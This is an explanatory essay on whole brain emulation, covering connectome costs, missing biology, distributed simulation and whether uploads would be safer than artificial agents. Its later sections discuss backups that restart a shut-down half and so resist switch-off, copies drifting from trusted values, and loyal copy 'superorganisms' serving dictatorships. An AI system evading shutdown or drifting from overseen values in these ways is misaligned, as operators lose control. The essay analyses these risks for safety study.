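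In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain for a map would cost $200–300 million, and that having people correct the map would cost another $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, and the full project might take 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, published in January 2026, estimates that the map would cost about $100 million and take about five years.

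The lower estimate relies on three recent methods. The first soaks the brain in a polymer that swells it to twenty times its normal size, so that light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. The second makes neurons produce different combinations of proteins, which show up as different colours, so neighbouring cells are easier to tell apart. The third is PATHFINDER, a Google program that traces neurons and can check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate a mouse brain would take 5 to 7 million hours, so more than a hundred copies of the program would have to run continuously for five years. That is feasible, but nobody has yet used the three methods together on anything close to a whole mouse brain.

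Costs per neuron give another way to compare the estimates. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the arithmetic is simple:

- Mouse: 70 million neurons × $100 = $7 billion
- Human: 86 billion neurons × $100 = $8.6 trillion

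The mouse total is close to the bottom of Wellcome's range. Asimov Press's figure of $100 million is about $1.43 per neuron, which would require costs to fall another seventyfold. At that price per neuron, a human map would still cost about $120 billion.

There are good reasons to doubt it would hold. A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons in 0.08 cubic millimetres, while a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has about 120,000, so there is roughly ten times as much tissue to photograph per mouse neuron. Mammalian neurons are also larger and have more elaborate branches, so the software has more chances to make mistakes. The mouse sample has over 4,000 synapses per neuron, compared with about 360 in the fly. In a human sample of similar size, researchers had identified about 16,000 cells but fully corrected only 104 neurons. Even the $100 is partly an estimate, because researchers are still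 correcting the zebrafish maps.

The price could also keep falling, as it did between the worm and the fish. But these sums cover only the map, and the computers needed to run the upload would be a further expense. Recording neural activity may be the harder limit. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1 percent of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to rule out complete recordings of mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. Anyone making a human upload would therefore have to work out what most of the neurons do from their structure, which researchers can't yet do reliably even in a fly.

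### What a wiring map leaves out

The first missing measurement is synapse strength. Shiu and colleagues counted the synapses and gave every one the same strength, though real synapses differ. Researchers can estimate the missing values by training a model to do a task. The Transmitter reports that Srinivas Turaga's team at Janelia built 50 models of the fly's visual system from the same connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the team trained the models to detect motion, and that training adjusted settings such as synapse strength for each cell type. The trained networks reproduced several known properties of the fly's visual neurons. This method works where scientists know what a circuit is for, but they couldn't specify the task for most of a human brain.

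Also missing are neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and many neuropeptides that change how neurons respond, often without passing through a synapse. A hungry fly and a full one have nearly the same wiring but react differently to sugar. The worm's wiring has been known since 1986, and simulations have since reproduced its crawling and some of its senses, but not its full range of behaviour. In 2023, researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one by one and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't match the wiring, in part because the neurons were also communicating through chemicals outside the synapses.

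Finally, a connectome records the connections at one moment, but not the rules by which experience changes them. This omission matters less for a fly than it would for a person. Mineault points out that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning shapes the mammalian cortex much more. An upload without learning rules might have the person's old memories, if the map captured them, but like a chatbot with fixed weights, it could form no lasting new ones.

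### No agreed test

Even a team that filled all these gaps would have trouble proving it. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation. One existing benchmark, ZAPBench, tests how well models predict neural activity in a zebrafish larva, using a two-hour recording of more than 70,000 neurons. A model can score well by learning patterns in the recording, without representing how the neurons are wired, and at least one already has over short periods. Such benchmarks can therefore give a simulation as high a score as an emulation.

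Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that disturb the system, for example by silencing the same neuron in the animal and the model and comparing what happens. Shiu's team did this for feeding, one small part of what a fly does. Preserving Hope sets a much higher standard. An uploaded fly should respond to new situations as the original would have, and scientists should be able to trust that the results of experiments on it apply to living flies. Without a test of this kind, nobody could say how an upload would behave in a situation its makers hadn't tried, or whether it would be safe. Eon is drafting its own framework for grading uploads and plans to ask for comments, but the field would be better off if the grades did not come from a company selling the idea.

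A first test of whether a copy reproduces an individual fly could use a simple habit, such as a tendency to turn left rather than right. Even genetically identical flies differ in such habits, which persist for days. Researchers could measure a fly's habit, map its brain and see whether the copy turned the same way. They would need to repeat this with many flies, since a copy with no trace of the original would still pick the right direction half the time.

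## Running one mind on many machines

The fly brain model can run on one modern GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip that runs most AI systems. A human upload would need thousands of GPUs running one mind together, whereas the thousands of chatbot instances in a data centre each handle their own conversations.

### One mind or several

The notation for emulations helps to show the difference. Suppose engineers divide an upload between two machines, A and B. The next state of A's part is

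x_A(t+1) = f_A(I, x_A(t), x_B(t − d)),

where d is the time a signal takes to get from B to A. To calculate this, A needs part of B's internal state. If A and B held two separate minds in conversation, A would receive only B's output, such as a sentence, and little would go wrong if it arrived a second late.

The difference is one of degree. Two people on the phone exchange a few words a second, while about 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain. Humphrys's World-Wide-Mind would have fallen in between, because its components exchanged suggested actions and a few numbers at each step. By this standard, agents that send each other messages are still separate minds, however closely they cooperate, while a language model instance running on eight chips is a single process.

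### The largest brain simulations so far

Researchers already run single brain simulations across thousands of machines. The table lists the largest recent simulations, with a smaller monkey model for comparison. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Computing time per second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 seconds |
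| Part of monkey cortex (2025) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | About 15 seconds |
| Human brain, Fudan University (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 seconds |
| Human brain, CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

The mouse simulation has the most detailed neurons. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and covers 86 connected regions, according to RIKEN's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations*. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of its makers, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. But the simulation's connections never change, it lacks neuromodulators, and its sensory input is crude. Arkhipov thinks a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, though he warned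 that being able to run a model doesn't make it complete or accurate.

The two human models have the right number of neurons, but their wiring is mostly guesswork. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) used scans of one author's brain to estimate the number of neurons in each small block of tissue, based on its grey matter, and the likelihood of connections between blocks. The model fills in the individual connections at random and uses the same simple type of neuron as the fly model. Asimov Press points out that the scan's resolution was a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and that the model had about 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times too few. The run covered about five minutes of brain activity, which would take ten hours at 120 times slower than real time.

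Lu and colleagues also compared the model with the person it was based on, who is one of the authors. At rest, the scanner signal calculated from the model had a correlation of 0.93 with his real one, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they had tuned the model to follow those same signals, using a smaller network of 200 million neurons. Much larger networks built to the same recipe gave very similar signals, so a good match is weak evidence that the individual neurons are right. When he rated how pleasant some pictures were, the average correlation fell to 0.53, even though the team had worked out the model's visual input from his recorded brain activity. The model is a simulation by the definitions used for uploads.

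Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, used a similar method to run a model with twice as many synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They added the delays between neurons that the Fudan model omits, but left out learning because they thought the biological evidence was too limited to set its rules for a whole brain.

One of their ways of saving memory would not work for an upload. Their program regenerates a neuron's connections each time the neuron fires, instead of storing them, by starting a random number generator from the same seed. In a test on under 1 percent of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the usual amount. The method works because the model's connections were generated randomly and never change. For an upload, the computer would have to store the person's connections, which are not random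 and change with experience.

In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from runs on up to 1,024 GPUs to a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Futurism reported that the team had shown such a network could run on the German supercomputer JUPITER, but the runs were on a different machine. At the scale they mainly report, the GPUs held about 230 million neurons. For bigger networks, they had four processes each build only its own share of the network, and no signals passed through it. They also ran the monkey model in the table, which represents each of 32 visual areas with a one-square-millimetre patch.

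### Why the processors wait

Faster processors alone would do little to increase these speeds. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are now memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between chips (how much data they can carry each second). *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper on the Fudan model, also describes the bottleneck as memory and communication rather than computation.

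Memory capacity is the simplest part of the problem. Storing one four-byte number for each of 100 trillion synapses takes 400 terabytes. The GPUs in the Fudan run had 16 gigabytes each, or about 224 terabytes in total, so even this minimum would not have fit.

The computer also has to fetch the numbers from memory. When a neuron fires, the program looks up thousands of synapses whose targets are scattered across memory and does only a small sum for each, so it spends most of its time fetching. This work increases as neurons fire more often. The Fudan model took 65 seconds to simulate one second when its neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times a second.

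CerebroSim's messages between machines averaged 357 bytes, but the network links work efficiently only with packets of several kilobytes. Messages sent one at a time would use about 4 percent of a link's capacity. The program therefore bundles messages going the same way and forwards them in several hops. It sends signals that are due immediately first and uses spare moments for those due later. These techniques made the whole program 59 to 262 percent faster than the standard method, but it still sustained only about 1 percent of the arithmetic its processors could do in theory.

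The gap between processing speed and bandwidth has grown for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that every two years, processing speed has increased by a factor of about 3, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and the bandwidth between chips by 1.4. Over ten years, those rates would increase processing speed by a factor of about 240, memory bandwidth by about 10 and the bandwidth between chips by about 5.

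Most simulations update every neuron and synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds, even if nothing has happened. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that updating them only when signals arrive could cut the computing roughly a hundredfold. Some specialised chips already work this way. The savings are smaller for detailed neuron models, which change continuously, and for densely connected networks where many neurons fire at once.

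### How far apart the parts can be

No improvement in links can remove the delay set by the speed of light. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signal in the brain takes τ milliseconds and the emulation runs s times faster than real time, the two machines can be no further apart than

distance = 200 km × τ / s.

| Delay in the brain | Real time | 1,000 times faster | 65 times slower |
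|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 20 km | 20 m | 1,300 km |
| 1 ms | 200 km | 200 m | 13,000 km |
| 10 ms | 2,000 km | 2 km | 130,000 km |

Parts of a mind that exchange signals every millisecond must therefore be within 200 kilometres of each other, or within 200 metres if the emulation runs a thousand times faster. Considering delay alone, an emulation as slow as the Fudan model could run on machines spread over much of the planet.

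Real limits are tighter, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment at each end adds delay. On LineShine, a single hop between nodes takes 1.07 microseconds. At a thousand times normal speed, a signal that normally takes 1 millisecond would have to arrive in 1 microsecond, so it would be late even between adjacent nodes.

Signals between distant brain regions take longer, which loosens the limit. In CerebroSim, the delays ranged from 1 to 354 time steps and averaged 75.7. If a step is the usual 0.1 milliseconds, the average delay is about 7.6 milliseconds. In a real-time simulation, a signal could cross 1,500 kilometres of fibre in that time. These delays come from statistical distributions rather than measurements of one person, but they suggest how engineers might divide an upload. The engineers would keep closely connected neurons on neighbouring machines and cut the brain where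 even the fastest signals take several milliseconds, because the shortest delay across the cut limits how far apart the machines can be.

The gap between the two hemispheres is an obvious place to cut. If each of the 200 million fibres carried ten signals a second, and each signal needed a four-byte label, the link would need to carry 64 gigabits a second. A LineShine node has 25 times that capacity. Two nearby data centres could probably support the link in real time, but a home broadband connection could not, which is a problem for plans like Goertzel's to run most of an agent's processing on users' computers.

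### Splitting one language model

A language model doesn't have to match the speed of a biological brain, but the GPUs running a single instance still have to exchange data constantly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, several times what a typical GPU can hold. Its calculations are done in layers, and each layer uses the result of the one before.

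Developers commonly combine two ways of dividing the model. In tensor parallelism, they cut each layer into slices and put each slice on a different chip. The chips have to combine their partial results, typically twice per layer, before any of them can continue. In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds several whole layers and passes its result to the next.

Suppose a model has 80 layers and runs at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, so that data takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel between them. If each layer is split between the sites, they must exchange results 160 times for every word fragment, which adds at least 0.8 seconds per fragment. If one site holds the first 40 layers and the other holds the rest, the data makes one round trip per fragment, which adds at least 10 milliseconds.

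An instance can therefore run in two cities, but a company has little reason to do it. Links inside a data centre are faster and more reliable, and a fault at either site would stop the instance. It is simpler to put a full copy of the model at each site and send users to whichever has spare capacity.

People without a data centre have more to gain from splitting a model across machines. Petals, presented by Alexander Borzunov and colleagues in 2022, let volunteers contribute GPUs over the open internet. Each volunteer's machine held a few consecutive layers, and the user's computer found a chain of machines that covered the whole model. Petals ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, at about one word fragment a second. In 2023 the team reported speeds up to ten times those of the usual workaround, loading a model into a single GPU piece by piece. Petals was fast enough for a patient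 person to chat with, but much slower than commercial services. Training can tolerate longer gaps in communication, because distant sites can work separately and exchange weights only occasionally, but generating an answer requires a pass through every layer for each new word fragment.

### Crashes and saved states

The more machines a mind runs on, the more often one of them will fail. If each of 18,432 nodes fails once in five years on average, one of them will fail about every 2.4 hours. The standard protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the program's whole state from which it can restart.

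Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses more work in each crash. A rule that John Young published in 1974 gives the best interval as approximately

T = √(2CM),

where C is the time it takes to save and M is the average time between failures. If an upload's state takes up 400 terabytes and the storage system can write 4 terabytes a second, each save takes 100 seconds. With a failure every 2.4 hours, the best interval is about 22 minutes, and an average crash would erase about 11 minutes of the upload's experience.

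All the machines have to save their state at the same moment of brain time. If one machine saves its part slightly later than another, some signals may be missing from both saved copies, and others may arrive twice after a restart. The saved copies also have to include signals that have left one neuron but not yet reached the next.

Restarting an upload from a checkpoint doesn't undo what it did after the checkpoint was saved. If the upload paid a bill ten minutes before the crash, it may wake with no memory of the payment and pay again. Engineers could reduce this risk by keeping a record, on separate machines, of everything the upload received and did. If the program always produces the same result from the same state and inputs, they could recover the lost memories by replaying the inputs from the last checkpoint, while blocking the upload from repeating actions it had already taken.

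Chatbots are easier to restore because their weights stay fixed, so another instance can continue the conversation from the saved text. Petals could also recover in the middle of an answer, because the user's computer kept the data it had sent to each machine and resent it to a replacement if that machine disappeared. If an agent stops while using tools, the saved text may not show whether its last action went through, which is the same problem the upload had with the bill.

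### When two halves both carry on

A broken link between two sites can cause more trouble than a broken machine, because messages stop in both cases and neither site can detect which has failed. If both sites then act as the main site, engineers call this "split brain".

Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002 that when parts of a data service lose contact with each other, the service cannot guarantee both that it will answer every request and that its answers will be consistent. Many databases handle this by majority vote. If five machines hold copies of the data, a group of at least three may continue and a smaller group must stop. This works because every machine has a full copy, but when a mind is split between two sites, neither site has a full copy or a majority.

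The safest response is to freeze both halves until the link returns. The upload would lose time but none of its memories. If both halves keep running, each will lack the signals it normally gets from the other. Surgeons have cut most of the fibres between the hemispheres in some people with severe epilepsy, and many of these patients managed everyday life well. But their hemispheres still shared a body and the lower parts of the brain, while an upload's halves might act separately in two cities. When the link returned, the signals could resume because each site would still hold different neurons, but each half would remember things the other had missed.

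Backups make matters worse. If each site keeps a saved copy of the other half and starts it when contact is lost, there are then two complete minds with the same past, and both may spend the same money or make conflicting promises. When the link returns, the operator has two versions of every neuron. A database can combine two shopping lists by keeping every item on either, but nobody knows how to combine two sets of changed synapses into one person.

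The same backups could make the system hard to switch off. If an operator shuts down one site, software at the other may treat the shutdown as a fault and restart the missing half. One remedy is to give each site a permission to run that expires after, say, a minute unless a central service renews it. A site that lost contact would stop by itself, and an operator could stop the whole mind by not renewing the permissions. But the mind would also stop whenever the central service failed.

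## Would uploaded people be safer than artificial agents?

Expiring permissions would let an operator stop an upload, but some AI safety researchers have hoped that nobody would need to, because an upload would be a person with human values. They proposed uploading people before anyone builds AGI, and letting the uploads help to make it safe. Anna Salamon presented the idea in a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, after working on it with the researcher Carl Shulman. She thought it would probably improve humanity's chances. The argument needs four premises:

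1. An upload keeps the values of the person it copies.
2. It still has them after engineers copy it, speed it up or edit it.
3. Uploads arrive early enough to matter.
4. Research on uploads does not first produce brain-inspired AI that is nobody's upload.

The claim that an upload starts with human values is the most plausible of these. The claim about timing is the weakest.

### A person's values, and a person's faults

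If an upload reproduces the internal causes of someone's behaviour, it also reproduces whatever makes that person keep a promise or dislike cruelty. Nobody has to write those values down or train them into a machine, which is a hard part of making an artificial agent safe. But people with ordinary human values have done terrible things, as Salamon acknowledged by showing a picture of marching soldiers. None of those people had the power that a fast, copyable mind might have.

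One reply is to choose the person carefully. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare the choice to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves". They would invite volunteers aged 21 to 65 worldwide. They would exclude anyone with a significant brain injury, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violence, as well as the research team and its relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. Their ideal candidate is content with life, cares about people in general and has little interest in power. Applicants would answer questionnaires, and the best would then live with each other and the researchers for as long as the budget allowed.

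This would probably screen out some bad choices, but it tests people only in ordinary life, and they know they are being assessed. Months in a shared house may reveal who is patient, but not how that person would behave with a thousand copies and no need for sleep. Feygin and colleagues also want the questionnaires to be rather tedious, to put off less interested people. That would favour those who most want to be uploaded, and such eagerness isn't obviously a good quality in a candidate. The paper's best suggestion is to upload a team of AI safety researchers together, because a mistake about one person would then matter less.

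Choosing the right person to upload helps only if the copy is accurate. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical emulation that behaves like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly drifts away from human behavior, because its makers used machine learning to fill gaps in their brain data. Training can make such a model more useful without making it any more human. The makers of the virtual fly also filled gaps this way, using trained programs to move its legs. An emulated person might lack whatever stopped the original from hurting people, and no agreed test would reveal this.

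Finding and fixing such faults could also wrong the upload. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation based on brain scans from thousands of volunteers. She goes through the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error before she can think coherently, including a stage that resembles dreaming or psychosis. To make her safe, her makers confine her, watch her, secretly place her in virtual situations and modify her goals. These are normal things to do to software, but doing them to a person is usually wrong. The more human an upload is, the stronger the case for trusting it, but the harder it is to justify treating it like software. Bradley and Saad think safe and ethical treatment may be possible, but they want developers to wait until they know how to achieve it.

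### One engineer, a thousand copies

We have no experience of copying a trustworthy person. Suppose a company uploads an engineer who has looked after a power grid for twenty years without once abusing her access, then makes 1,000 copies and sends each to a different workplace. At first the copies agree about nearly everything. After a year they have 1,000 years of experience between them. One has lived through a bitter strike, another has befriended a political extremist, and a third has become bored.

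Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of changing so much that the company would no longer trust her with the grid. On average, ten copies will change. If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one copy goes bad is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰,

or more than 99.99 percent. Even if each copy's chance is only one in a thousand, the chance of at least one bad copy is about 63 percent. A record good enough for one employee is not good enough for a thousand of them with the same access.

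The changes would not be independent, because the copies share the engineer's weaknesses. An argument or a bribe that works on one will probably work on many others. Anyone who stole a saved copy could also practise on it, restarting it after each failed attempt. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link much of the risk to computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if it is easy to steal.

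Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed a way to prevent drift. The company would save the engineer's state and thoroughly test copies of it, using psychological examinations, staged temptations and direct inspection of the software. Each copy would work for a short time, after which the company would delete it and start another from the same saved state. If the company did this every evening, no copy would have more than a day of experience beyond the state it had tested.

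But every copy would also forget the previous day. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that this would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine all of it in one mind. A company would have to choose between keeping an engineer unchanged and letting her get better at her work.

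Resetting also does little to show that uploads are safer than artificial agents, because developers can restart any program from a saved state. A chatbot with fixed weights already starts each conversation this way. Shulman himself applied the argument to intelligent programs in general in a 2010 Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

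Speed makes supervision harder. If the engineer ran a thousand times faster than a biological brain, she would gain a thousand years of experience between annual reviews. Editing is even riskier. Shulman expected most experiments that imitated drugs or surgery to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, and Salamon warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". The premise that values survive is therefore reasonable for a few unedited copies running at normal speed, but much less reasonable for the fast, improved workforce that would make uploads most useful.

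### Selection for loyalty

Shulman expected competition to favour copies that don't object to deletion. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, as social insects do.

Such a group could save the engineer's state when she was rested and at her sharpest, start a copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. An engineer who wanted to keep living would refuse to take part. In an unregulated market where wages barely covered the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let those willing to be deleted outbid her for computers.

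Some people might be willing from the start to be deleted and restarted from a saved copy. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who holds this view may regard being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting what happened since the copy was made.

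Competition alone could produce a worse outcome than loyal workers. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) explored futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates what makes life worth caring about. For example, if a change to the software makes copies more productive but less capable of happiness, firms that refuse it may go out of business. Shulman thought superorganisms could help to stop this competition, because groups with stable values could more easily form a single world authority to regulate it.

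He also suggested how uploaded people might enforce a treaty. Two rival governments would send joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and the governments would regularly return them to their saved states, deleting what they had learned since. A country could then let them in without worrying that they would carry its secrets home. The idea is ingenious, but it relies on both sides trusting the computer that runs the inspectors.

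The same abilities could support a permanent dictatorship. A ruler could staff the army, the police and the civil service with copies of one loyal person and replace them before they had second thoughts. Shulman also worried that a superorganism might be more willing to start a war. Ordinary people would dread an attack that won the enemy's territory if retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attackers, but a superorganism might treat those losses as routine deletions and make new copies.

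Hanson doubted that this would spread so far. He pointed out that teams and firms often enforce shared values, but nations and species do so much less effectively because their parts adapt to different circumstances. Copies could get most of the benefits of cooperation from property, contracts and trade, and they would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other people's copies. He thought Shulman had shown, at most, that organisations of uploads might be somewhat larger than today's.

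Hanson is probably right about the scale, but a superorganism could be dangerous without governing the world. Orders to commit crimes sometimes fail because some of the people who receive them refuse. If the guards are a thousand copies of one person, a ruler has to find only one person who will obey. Competition also rewards loyalty to the group whatever the group is trying to do, so loyal copies won't necessarily have good values.

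### Minds that merge

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, considered a different way for minds to act as one: connecting two brains so closely that each could use the other's memories. An economist joined to a physicist might notice a link between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about. People joined in this way to pursue a common goal could also be sure that nobody in the group was only pretending to share it.

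Connecting two brains directly would require at least millions of links, and perhaps as many as connect the two halves of a single brain, whereas an implant from 2006 had 96 electrodes. A direct connection might also leave the two people with a single focus of attention, like a split-brain operation in reverse.

They preferred an "exocortex", a prosthesis that works as an extra piece of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. When parts of the cortex favour different interpretations of sensory input, signals from neighbouring areas influence which one prevails, until most areas represent the same thing. A prosthesis that followed the same rule and had enough connections would take part in this process and gradually become part of the person's mind. That would take at least days, and more likely months or years. Two people could then link their prostheses. As the biological brain aged, memories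 and functions would move to the prosthesis, until the person existed only there, as an upload.

Sotala and Valpola expected this to be easier than slicing and scanning a whole brain, partly because prostheses will get medical funding anyway. They assumed that the whole cortex processes information in one basic way. As evidence, they cited experiments in which surgeons redirected signals from young animals' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, which then developed visual representations. These experiments show that the cortex is flexible, but not that engineers understand how it processes information well enough to build more of it.

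The prosthesis route also weakens the safety argument. With a scan, researchers can compare the copy with the original. A prosthesis would start as a machine that learns from the brain and slowly takes over from it, so the brain might be gone by the time anyone suspected that the prosthesis's values had shifted.

If merging worked, it would answer Hanson's objection about the engineer's copies, because they could pool what they learned instead of forgetting it every night. But the company would first need the missing method for combining changed synapses, and that method would have to work for a thousand copies. A merged mind might also inherit the problems of its worst member. Sotala and Valpola describe enemies who build a flawed mind solely to join and damage a group, and a copy who took a bribe in June could damage a merged mind in the same way.

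They expected selection to be extremely strong here too. If the best worker in a field were 0.1 percent better than the next and agreed to unlimited copying, employers might all choose copies of her, and nobody would copy the runner-up. Minds that didn't care about remaining separate could gain a similar advantage by merging. Eventually, much of the population might be indifferent to personal identity because people who valued it had been copied less often.

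### Who owns, pays, votes and deletes

Suppose each of the engineer's copies does work worth $150,000 a year on hardware that costs $30,000 to rent. Together they produce a surplus of $120 million. If they own their labour, each keeps $120,000. But Sotala and Valpola describe a 1994 proposal by Hanson in which an employer pays an upload for the right to copy it and then employs the copy. Depending on the contract, the engineer might receive a single fee and the employer keep the rest.

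According to Shulman, a competitive market would soon remove the surplus. As long as copies earn more than they cost, somebody has a reason to make more, so wages fall and the price of computing rises until copies earn just enough to pay for their hardware. A copy who took a month off couldn't pay the rent, and the cloud provider would in practice decide whether to delete her.

Hanson was less troubled by this. He argued that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before anyone made them, including that life ends when the money runs out. But the original has to make that agreement, because the copy doesn't exist yet. She may be paid for it, and she won't be the one facing deletion. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an upload must honour a contract it didn't sign, and whether it would be ethical to terminate one that no longer sees the point of its work. They leave both questions open.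 The engineer's copy would at least remember agreeing, which is better than no consent at all. But after a year she has her own friends and memories to lose, and a promise made before she had them seems a poor reason to delete her.

Votes are even harder to divide. If every copy votes, a company could control a town of 900 voters by renting machines to run a thousand copies before the election. If the copies share one vote, a thousand people who may no longer agree have almost no say. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom argued that mass-produced minds could have very strong claims to resources and influence. They warned that ignoring those claims could be a moral catastrophe, but granting them naively could be a disaster for humanity. They proposed reforming moral norms and institutions, and deciding in advance which kinds of digital minds to create. Deciding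 in advance seems especially important, because it is easier to refuse to make a copy than to take away her vote or her computer once she exists.

### Whether uploads could come first

Salamon said she was least certain about whether uploads could arrive before AGI. She favored them partly because they could run fast. If one country led its rivals by four years and its uploads ran a thousand times faster than people, the uploads would have four thousand years to work on safety. With present methods, uploads would run slower than people. At the best speed of the Fudan University simulation, 65 times slower than real time, an upload would have about 22 days of working time in those four years.

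Eckersley and Sandberg reached nearly the opposite conclusion about hardware. They thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Each argument is sensible alone, but an upload can't have both advantages. An upload that runs slowly enough for society to adjust has little time to solve safety problems before AI developers make further progress.

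Brain emulation is now far behind artificial agents. The fly model does not learn, and a fly's brain has about one six-hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a human's, while AI agents in 2026 already write software and run errands on websites for paying customers. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay published by Asimov Press, makes the fairly hopeful forecast that a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades. Its author began studying emulation mainly to limit harm from advanced AI, in the hope that models drawn from human brains would share human values, but is now "less certain" of this because AI is developing so quickly, and gives more weight to uses in science and medicine.

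Forecasts for AGI are mostly earlier. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put it in the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and some laboratory leaders expect AGI within one to four years. Language models drafted most of the RAND report, with people checking it, and according to the report nobody has been able to test such forecasts against outcomes. Still, for uploads to come first, AGI would have to develop slowly and emulation quickly.

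For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, mostly researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and other academics, along with seven professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. The median estimates were a 20 percent chance that one would exist by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system.

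The dates deserve less weight than the expected order. Caviola and Saad say their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. For 2040, the median estimate was about 50 percent among researchers on digital minds but 15 percent among the forecasters. The survey also covered consciousness, not safety, and consciousness alone would not give a machine-learning system a human's values.

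A long pause in AI development could let emulation arrive before AGI. One consideration raised in the survey was that this would happen only if countries agreed to a moratorium on AGI based on machine learning. In Bradley and Saad's story about Emma, governments ban larger AI models after a series of disasters in the 2030s, and human emulation arrives around 2080. Advanced AI could also speed up emulation by automating the research, and Salamon mentioned a plan in which a partly controlled AI helps to create uploads, who then build a better AI. But people would have to trust a powerful AI with that work before the uploads existed, so the uploads could not protect them from the first such system.

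### What half an emulation is worth

Research on uploads might also bring AGI closer. Salamon listed three things uploading needs: hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. All three also help people build brain-like AI.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* raises the serious objection that researchers will be able to emulate useful parts of the brain long before they can emulate a person. An accurate model of how the cortex learns, for example, could be valuable to an AI company even if it had nobody's memories or conscience. The essay estimates that solving 5 to 95 percent of the problem of whole brain emulation would be bad for the world, and that a project is much more likely to stop in that range than to finish.

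One possible answer is to copy the brain without trying to understand it. Eckersley and Sandberg suggested that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscience fully understands them, though they held this view only weakly. According to the essay, wiring maps alone may be harmless or even helpful, but they leave out the brain's learning rules. The essay's guess is that an emulation without those rules, accurate for perhaps a minute, would be about as useful as a modern language model, which already exists. An upload would need the learning rules to be worth having, but those rules are also what AI companies would most want.

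A closed project could try to keep its discoveries secret until the whole upload worked. According to the essay, such a large project probably couldn't run for so many years without leaks. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively prefer open research to secrecy, assuming that the computers running emulations can be kept secure.

There is little evidence so far that the danger is real. The essay concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI, and says this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far. AI developers may also not need ideas from the brain. In that case emulation research would do little harm, but AGI would probably arrive without it, long before any upload could help.

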